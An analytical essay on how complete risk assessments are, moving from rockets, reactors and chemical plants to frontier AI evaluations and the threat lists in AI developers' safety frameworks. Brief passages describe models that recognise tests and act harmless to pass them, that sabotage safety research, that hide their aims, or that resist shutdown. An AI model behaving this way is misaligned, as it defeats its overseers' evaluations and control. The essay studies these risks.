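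These multiples are rough. Most rows in the table depend on a single programme, and Benjamin and colleagues do not present them as rules for every case. The evidence is strong enough to reject a margin of zero for a new system, but much too weak to choose between a multiple of 2 and one of 4. An engineer who compares only the known risks with a safety limit is assuming a margin of zero.

The top row is a partial answer to another objection, that analyses improve with experience. They do, and the total risk of each rocket studied roughly halved over about 40 flights, but this was because engineers fixed each hidden fault after it had caused a failure. Without new failures, analysis did not reliably improve. NASA's estimate of the Shuttle's risk fell from 1 in 131 in 1995 to 1 in 234 in 1998, but the fuller models built after Columbia gave estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

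### Omissions that analysts already know about

John Garrick, who helped create the table of scenarios in 1981 and led several early studies of reactor risk, came to see incompleteness as the leading criticism of the method. In his keynote address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (2018), he argued that analysts mostly know how to do more complete assessments but choose not to because regulations don't require them.

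His examples come from nuclear power. He said Fukushima Unit 1 lost the ability to cool its reactor because people had not fully understood how the safety logic of certain valves would behave in a damaged plant. He complained that analysts often neglect the timing of emergency steps, such as venting the containment building, and rarely model how a plant would recover. He wanted assessments to include accidents at several reactors at once, failures of power and communications around the site, and sabotage.

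All of these are known omissions. If Garrick is right, more money and stricter rules would get analysts to include much of the risk they now leave out. This fits Three Mile Island, where an analyst could have examined the control room. Money and rules would help less with failures that nobody has recognised, since a regulator can't specifically require an analysis of them.

### People rarely notice a missing branch

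Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people spot the gaps in an incomplete analysis, using a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full version, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. Participants estimated how often each branch they saw would be to blame.

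The removed causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by whatever the first group had given to those branches. It grew by far less:

| Diagram shown | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it received |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | – | 7.8% |
| Without starting system, ignition system and vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

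Participants moved only about a sixth of the missing probability in the first case and just over a quarter in the second, and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics also moved too little, and asking people to think about what was missing helped only partly.

Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants may have reinterpreted the remaining branches, for example by counting a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. That would explain part of the shift without any forgetting. The shares treated as correct are also the first group's opinions, not statistics on real cars. Still, the gap is large, and most participants knew the subject from experience. Experts reviewing a list of AI threats may have less experience to draw on.

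### How many hazards do structured methods find?

Engineers have developed systematic procedures so that they need not rely on anyone noticing a gap. In the early 1980s a Danish chemical company, Grindsted Products, and Risø National Laboratory measured how well several of these procedures worked on one new methanol distillation unit. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) defines completeness as either the proportion of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds or the proportion of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss. The researchers could measure only the proportion of sources found.

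The team began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers go through the plant one vessel at a time and ask what would happen if, say, the pressure rose too high. Next they asked what would follow if the operator did each step of the operating procedure too early, too late, in the wrong direction or not at all. Then they used a checklist built from some 2,000 accidents, and finally a safety officer's checks.

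HAZOP alone found 35% of the roughly 200 hazards that were identifiable from the plant's drawings. Adding the analysis of operator errors raised this to 99%. HAZOP missed so many largely because the operating procedures had not been written when the team did it. When engineers started up the finished plant, they found about 20 more hazards that no one could have identified from the drawings, such as a drain that would have splashed hot water on the operator. The desk methods together had therefore found about 90% of all the hazards identified by then.

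This figure is an upper limit, because Taylor and colleagues assumed that they had found every hazard, and they wrote just after start-up, before years of operation might have revealed others. A count also gives a small splash the same weight as a fire. In the last days of testing, the team discovered that a single electronic failure could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. They had noted the problem months before, but had worded the note ambiguously and fixed only part of the problem.

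A later study, *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006), compared the hazards identified separately by two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Independent auditors matched the two lists halfway through the work and again at the end, and the second auditor did not see the first one's results. Halfway through, the contractors had found 56 hazards between them, but only 22 were on both lists. By the end they had 46, of which 35 were on both lists. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation.

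Caseley and colleagues then estimated how many hazards both teams had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals:

N = (N₁ × N₂) / N₁₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hazards each team found, N₁₂ is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. The contractors' final lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, so the estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. By this estimate, each contractor had found roughly 85% to 88% of the hazards, and only about one was missed by both.

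The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If some hazards are hard for everyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low. These two contractors used the same standard and similar methods, so they probably shared some blind spots.

Caseley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Suokas, who compared HAZOP's findings with accident reports. HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards in the reports. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

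Measurements like these are rare. Palmer (2004), in *Evaluating and assessing process hazard analyses*, noted that engineers had few ways to judge whether a hazard analysis was complete. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, still called hazard identification the weakest part of risk assessment.

### What carries over to AI

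Several of the conditions that Benjamin and colleagues associate with large hidden risks apply to frontier AI. The technology is new, companies develop it under time pressure, and each generation extends the last beyond what its developers fully understand. On the Benjamin scale, this would suggest a margin of at least twice the known risk. But evaluators can't use that multiple directly, because it applies to a probability of harm, and most dangerous-capability evaluations produce a task score instead.

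Hidden risks in rockets also fell because engineers flew much the same vehicle dozens of times. AI developers replace or update their models within months, and an update can remove dangers but also add them, as the change to the Shuttle's foam did. But millions of people may use a new model in its first weeks, so common faults can surface much faster than in a rocket that flies a few times a year. Rare or concealed misuse may not surface as quickly, since nobody has to report it and it may leave no wreckage to investigate.

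The hazard studies had another advantage over AI evaluations. Taylor and colleagues worked from a drawing with a limited number of vessels and a procedure with 15 steps. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a general-purpose model can do, or of the settings in which people will use it. Finding 90% of the hazards in a small distillation unit is therefore little reason to expect AI evaluators to find 90%. The team's experience with combining methods is more useful, because the second method succeeded by starting from the operator's actions instead of the equipment.

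Deliberate misuse is the largest difference, because attackers, unlike failing parts, may look for threats that analysts left off their list. Dezfuli and colleagues note that most adversaries prefer unexpected attacks because these are more likely to succeed, and that the likelihood of an attack can change quickly with politics. They advise analysts to assume that the attack happens and to estimate its chance of success. Past accident rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people will misuse an AI model in ways its evaluators left out, and leaving a threat off the list could make it more attractive to attackers.

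## Can a probability be put on risks nobody has listed?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 drew an objection that more careful work could not answer. A risk analysis lists a finite number of scenarios, but infinitely many things could go wrong, so every analysis is incomplete. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critic is worried about the scenarios nobody has thought of.

Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a list of reactor risks would be incomplete, but not that nobody should build reactors. They replied that the alternatives have dangers too, and that a list of those would also be incomplete. This reply works best when the options are equally new. If one has been used for years and the other never has, the new one probably has more unlisted risks, as the record of rockets suggests. An AI company choosing between releasing a new model and keeping the old one in service is closer to this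 second case.

Their extra row for everything not listed elsewhere makes the table complete by definition. The critic's worry then becomes the question of what probability to give this residual category. One piece of evidence is always available. Nothing in the category has happened yet, because anything that had would have its own row.

Bayes' theorem shows how much that evidence is worth. If unlisted accidents occur at random at an average rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). The analyst multiplies the earlier probability of each possible rate by this chance:

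p(φ | no events in T years) ∝ p(φ) × e^(−φT)

Suppose reactors have run for 500 years in total without an unlisted accident. An analyst who began by giving equal probability to a rate of one per 100 years and one per 10,000 years would now give the higher rate a probability of less than 1%. But if the two rates were one per 10,000 years and one per million, the probability of the higher rate would fall only from 50% to 49%. Such a record can nearly rule out frequent unlisted accidents, but estimates for rare ones still depend mostly on what the analyst assumed at the start.

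### What a clean record can rule out

Doctors often use a simpler calculation that needs no starting assumption about the rate. If an event has probability r in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 independent trials is 95%. An evaluator who has run 300 trials without a failure can therefore use 1% as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

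Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures when people use a system heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a million requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. For any scoring rule, safety threshold and maximum number of trials an evaluator can run, there is a harm rate below which no clean result is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

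The trials also have to be independent, and published AI results often don't provide a suitable n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one reported result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as n. A reported 0% with no denominator is even less useful, because it could be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

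Knowledge from outside the trials can change the answer a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. But if doctors expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was no more than five times as high, Bayes' theorem would give a 95% bound of 0.11%. The answer still depends on a choice when statisticians try to assume nothing, because they have several standard ways of doing so, and these give very different results when the count is zero.

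A pessimistic bound can also mislead anyone who uses it in a later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had tested about 13,000 babies without a false alarm. The calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with the team's best estimate of that rate.

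*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how adding several upper bounds together exaggerates the total risk. Suppose a model is tested for ten different failures, with 300 trials for each, and none occurs. The 95% upper bound on each failure rate is about 1%, and adding the ten bounds gives 10%. But if the ten rates added up to 10%, the evaluator would expect to see about 30 failures. The correct 95% bound on their sum is still 1%.

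This arithmetic does not cover failures that nobody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no adverse effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Similarly, an evaluator who checks only whether a model wrote a working exploit could record 300 clean trials even if the transcripts contained evidence of another danger.

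### Counting past surprises

A related flaw is that the residual category always appears to have no past events, because analysts give each unforeseen event its own row once it happens. An analyst would have counted no events in the category before the accident at Three Mile Island, and could have still counted none afterwards by adding the accident to the list. A fairer measure is how often analysts have had to add a row for an unforeseen event.

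The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this kind of evidence:

Chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of incidents so far, and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 50 incidents with an AI model, and five kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 10%. This is because, if we set aside each of the 50 incidents in turn, five of them are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 49.

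Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme had met a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company decided mostly by experience. Böhme proposed treating each behaviour of the program as a species and using ecologists' methods for estimating how many species remain undiscovered. If a tester has found no bugs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will produce new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it will reveal a bug, since a bug would itself be new behaviour.

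John Rushby, a computer scientist, argued in the 1990s that such extrapolation is unsound for software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load, but a program can behave normally on one input and crash on a nearly identical one. Böhme replies that the estimate needs a random sample, not smooth behaviour, just as an ecologist can estimate how many beetles are still undiscovered without assuming that one beetle resembles the next.

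The same approach can estimate how many kinds nobody has seen, using f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

Unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If four kinds of incident have occurred twice, the company in the example should expect about three unseen kinds. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind would fall from 10% to about 2% after another 50 incidents, according to Böhme's formula for further testing, provided the model and its use stayed the same.

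Böhme notes that the estimate covers only bugs that the testing tool can recognise and inputs that it can generate. A tool that detects memory errors may miss an attack that gives an intruder extra privileges. If an app fails when the phone's battery is low, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, so the estimate won't include it. The result therefore applies only to an attacker whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

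For AI incidents, the estimate can depend entirely on how a "kind" is defined. If the company files all 50 incidents under "misuse", no kind has occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. If it describes each incident in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate is 100%. Software testers can count natural units, such as the branches of a program, but AI evaluators have to invent theirs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a standard name for the main failure in a recorded session, with supporting quotations and a confidence score. This makes labelling more consistent, but someone still has to decide how broad each name should be.

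### When the argument itself may be wrong

Counting needs incidents, and for a catastrophe there may be none to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start instead from the chance that a risk analysis contains a serious mistake. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

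P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), the chance that its argument has a serious flaw is 10⁻³, and the probability of catastrophe if it does is 10⁻². The total probability is then about 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Ord and colleagues' example uses 10⁻³ for the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, which gives a total of just over one in a million.

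The chance that the report contains a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. High stakes don't guarantee care, either. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

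The main example is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, New York, below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth being destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

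Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it, but if the original figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The correction matters little when the original figure is substantial, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are very far from tiny. The correction is therefore more useful for a developer's claim that releasing a particular model carries almost no risk than for a forecast about AI as a whole.

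In such a claim, A could be the statement that the list of threats is complete enough, which is one of the numbered claims in Anthropic's August risk report. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.1% risk of disaster if A is true. If there is a 30% chance that the list has a serious gap, and a 2% risk of disaster if it does, the total risk is 0.67%. If the risk given a gap is only 0.2%, the total is 0.13%. The total depends heavily on the risk given a gap, which is the number analysts know least about. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the equivalent number should be for colliders.

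"Probing the Improbable" recommends adding independent arguments, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider did this for black holes. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that any that did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge and become dangerous, and that if they did, old stars would already show the damage. Three AI evaluations that start from the same list of threats would not be independent in this way.

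Ord and colleagues also think the usual division between parameter and model uncertainty is too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young. No check of his model against the physics of the day could have revealed that it left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

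### Working backwards from the total

Two of the engineers behind the safety margins in the previous section also looked for a way to put unknown causes into the risk model itself. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, start with a belief about how often the whole system will fail from any cause, and work out how much of that the known causes leave unexplained:

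P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

P_T is the total probability of failure, P_K is the probability of failure from known causes, and P_U is the probability of failure from unknown causes. If experience with similar systems suggests that P_T is 30%, and the risk model gives a P_K of only 10%, then P_U is (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 22%. This is slightly more than the 20-point difference between P_T and P_K because known and unknown causes could both occur at once. The calculation assumes the two are independent.

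The estimate of total risk should also depend on the risk model's result. Everett and Dezfuli introduce a completeness factor, P_K / P_T, the share of the total risk that the analysis has captured. They set it at about 30%, give or take 10 percentage points, roughly in line with NASA guidance for new systems like the Shuttle. If the model gives a risk of 10% and captures 30% of the total, the total is about 33%. Combining this with the earlier belief of 30% gives a final estimate of 32%, compared with 10% from the risk model alone.

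This method makes better use of successful flights than an ordinary risk model does. A long run of safe flights barely changes the calculated failure rate of a valve that engineers have already tested thousands of times, but it lowers P_U because it is good evidence against a large hidden fault.

The weak point is the belief about the total probability of failure. Everett and Dezfuli think engineers nearly always have one, because most systems are "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary". For example, the best rockets have failed about once in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new design will fail less than once in 500. AI evaluators have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a total, so they can only assume a value for P_U. They still have good reason to suspect gaps in their lists, since careful analysts in other fields left gaps in theirs, so Everett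 and Dezfuli go too far when they say that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes at all.

### Ranges instead of a single number

Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) faced a similar shortage of experience in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, because buried waste can remain dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. They distinguish a complete list of scenarios, which may be impossible, from a comprehensive one, which is good enough to decide whether the site is safe. Their 2019 presentation, *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, tests for comprehensiveness using "residual uncertainty", the range of risks that the available evidence allows. The site is safe if the whole range is below the legal limit, but the question remains open if the limit falls inside the range.

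In a demonstration on a near-surface repository, the probability of exceeding the safety limit was between 0.03% and 99%. Computer simulations narrowed this to between 3.3% and 86%. A single figure from the middle of either range would have hidden how little the analysts knew. But both ranges cover only the factors included in the model. In their review, Tosoni and colleagues concede that some important factors may stay unknown and are very unlikely ever to be listed. They still prefer methods based on probability, as long as the result is a range.

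*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), goes further and recommends measures other than probability. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6 because the person knows of one star. Plausibility, the share that the evidence does not rule out, is 4/6 because only two sides are certainly not stars. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but that single figure hides the person's ignorance, which is the gap between 1/6 and 4/6.

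An expert's view of AI catastrophe can likewise be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The groups were not asked for the three numbers, so the rows below show some possible readings of their answers.

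| Possible reading | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned, mostly ignorant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the groups' probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250. They see equally strong evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Separating the two kinds of evidence is useful for unlisted threats, because an evaluator can record ignorance about them without pretending to know how often they occur.

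Using these measures to make decisions is harder. When there is little evidence either way, almost any feared event has a Plausibility close to 100%, so the measure can't be used to decide which one to address first. Lohn also acknowledges that the rules for combining experts' views can give strange and conflicting results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. People also have less practice estimating their own ignorance than estimating probabilities.

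### New models, deliberate attacks and severe surprises

Counting methods assume that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, but AI companies keep replacing their models. Evaluators could give an old model's record partial weight, as Winkler and colleagues do for the old dye, but deciding how much is difficult. For example, thousands of clean trials on earlier models would have been poor evidence about the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, which rarely refused to help people evade biological screening.

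Misuse also breaks the assumption of random sampling. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would probably never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests then gives far too low a figure, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* limits its formula to independent requests for this reason. Misuse also breaks Everett and Dezfuli's assumption that known and unknown causes are independent. Attackers who find the listed routes blocked may move to an unlisted one, whereas fixing a rocket's known faults doesn't make its hidden ones more likely.

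The model's behaviour in tests may not be a random sample either. If the model recognises that it is being tested and follows a single strategy of appearing harmless, a thousand trials with no dangerous behaviour may reveal little beyond that strategy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that combining different kinds of evidence doesn't remove this limit when they all depend on the same strategy.

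The frequency of surprises is also little guide to their severity, and a row for "everything else" has no single consequence to enter. A 10% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind could mean a 10% chance of a new kind of billing error. Counting only severe incidents would make the estimate more relevant but leave very little data. If a company had recorded three severe incidents, each of a different kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a new kind would be 100%.

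## How are the named threats chosen, and how complete are the lists?

In the previous section's example, a developer's list of threats had a 30% chance of having a serious gap. That figure was invented, and a better estimate requires looking at how developers draw up their lists.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names the most serious dangers they test for and explains what they will do if a model proves capable of causing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and in May 2026 still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

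| Company | Named threats | Main grounds for naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | High expected damage, a clear role for AI, plausibility in light of history |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible |
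| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm |

"Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings" refers to a system that an organisation relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, for example by tampering with safety research on later models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also all worry about AI that does the work of AI researchers, because it could speed up progress faster than anyone can manage. Google DeepMind's list is the broadest and covers roughly everything on the other two. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists have no thresholds for manipulation or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's also has none for cyberattacks.

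### How a threat gets onto a list

A capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic set out its criteria in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report. It looks for threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, and to which AI adds something that other technologies do not. Sometimes it roughly estimates the expected damage, and sometimes it reasons informally. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done little damage, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change this. It also favours threats that would give little warning, and those that would help it prepare for other threats.

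Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths.

Some of these criteria concern the danger itself, but measurability depends on what evaluators know how to test. A threat could be severe, plausible and irreversible, and still fail OpenAI's criteria because nobody has found a way to measure it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company's evaluations currently focus on AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic's check against history has a similar weakness, since a threat without precedent has no record to support it.

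These omissions matter most when a model passes its evaluations. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for other domains of risk and learns from monitoring after release, but the rule doesn't account for domains that are missing from the list.

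### Why the lists are short

Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces stronger safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that these safeguards often partly carry over to other risks. OpenAI likewise sets a high bar for including a risk, so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention.

A test also needs a defined outcome, and defining one can take several attempts even when everyone agrees that the threat is serious. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. It was unclear whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI greatly accelerates research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic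 admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company with 50 thresholds would have to do this work for each one, and would probably do much of it badly.

A short list can cover most of the danger if severe risk is concentrated in a few threats. Anthropic expects that automated AI research could quickly bring on every other threat on its list "and more", so watching for it should also give some warning of dangers that the list leaves out, provided they would follow from a burst of progress and are not already posed by existing models. No record of AI catastrophes exists to show how concentrated the risk is, so the companies are relying on judgement.

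### How the lists have changed

In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, so a high score for persuasion alone could have blocked a release. In a clause on "unknown-unknowns", OpenAI also promised to keep searching for categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet recognised.

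The 2025 rewrite removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules for model behavior and its limits on political campaigning. The rewrite also moved nuclear and radiological weapons and some forms of autonomy into new "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds that trigger safeguards, and replaced the clause on unknown unknowns with a general risk assessment. The research categories still consist of dangers that somebody has named, although OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents them as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities.

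Google DeepMind added persuasion to its list of threats five months after OpenAI dropped it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the new category, harmful manipulation, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind had also developed new evaluations for it with human participants. Both companies could read the same research, so the difference is probably largely due to their criteria. Persuasion tends to work slowly and its effects are hard to trace, which makes it a poor fit for a list of immediate or irreversible harms.

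Google DeepMind's list has changed in other ways too. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a summary in the AI policy database AGORA, gives the original domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The second version, which AGORA also summarises, added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. The current version has no separate domain for autonomy. It widens biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harms that are significant but less than severe.

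Anthropic began in 2023 with a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and reduced the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The same revision added AI research as a threat and dropped a fixed set of tests, partly because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". The February 2026 rewrite added a separate threshold for misaligned AI. It no longer includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which an earlier version had grouped with chemical and biological ones.

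A threat's scope can also narrow while its name stays on the list. In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as the point at which AI can replace the few experts needed to develop them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A single heading can then hide untested scenarios, as with Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break".

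### Threats left out on purpose

Each company's first list left out threats that its later lists included. Anthropic's had no threshold for AI research, and Google DeepMind's had none for manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues had already included AI development, deception and persuasion among their nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, so the companies were adding threats that people in the field knew about but had not yet judged urgent or testable enough. The revisions are therefore good evidence that the companies update their lists in response to new arguments and findings, but they don't help much in estimating how many threats nobody has thought of.

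Nor does a later list have to be more complete. If Google DeepMind is right about manipulation, OpenAI's list became less complete in 2025.

Cyberattacks are the clearest deliberate omission today, with no threshold in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out of the core threat models.

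Anthropic has also disrupted kinds of misuse that fall well outside its thresholds. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). Only biological misuse clearly corresponds to one of the four thresholds. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Harmful activity in the other six areas also need not be catastrophic.

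Anthropic still addresses some threats that it left off its list. It investigates influence operations, and Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity work. A company can take such measures against a threat it knows it has omitted, but has no reason to take them against one it has never considered.

### What the European code requires

The European Union limits how far a company can narrow its list. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code gives them one way to comply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

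Signatories must also look for other risks. They first list the ways the model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. Signatories then examine the nature and sources of these risks, considering information about similar models, and decide which are systemic. For each systemic risk, they develop scenarios of how it could lead to harm.

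A company that follows the code therefore can't rely only on Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's three categories. Anthropic acknowledges that regulations may go further than its policy and addresses the additional requirements in separate documents.

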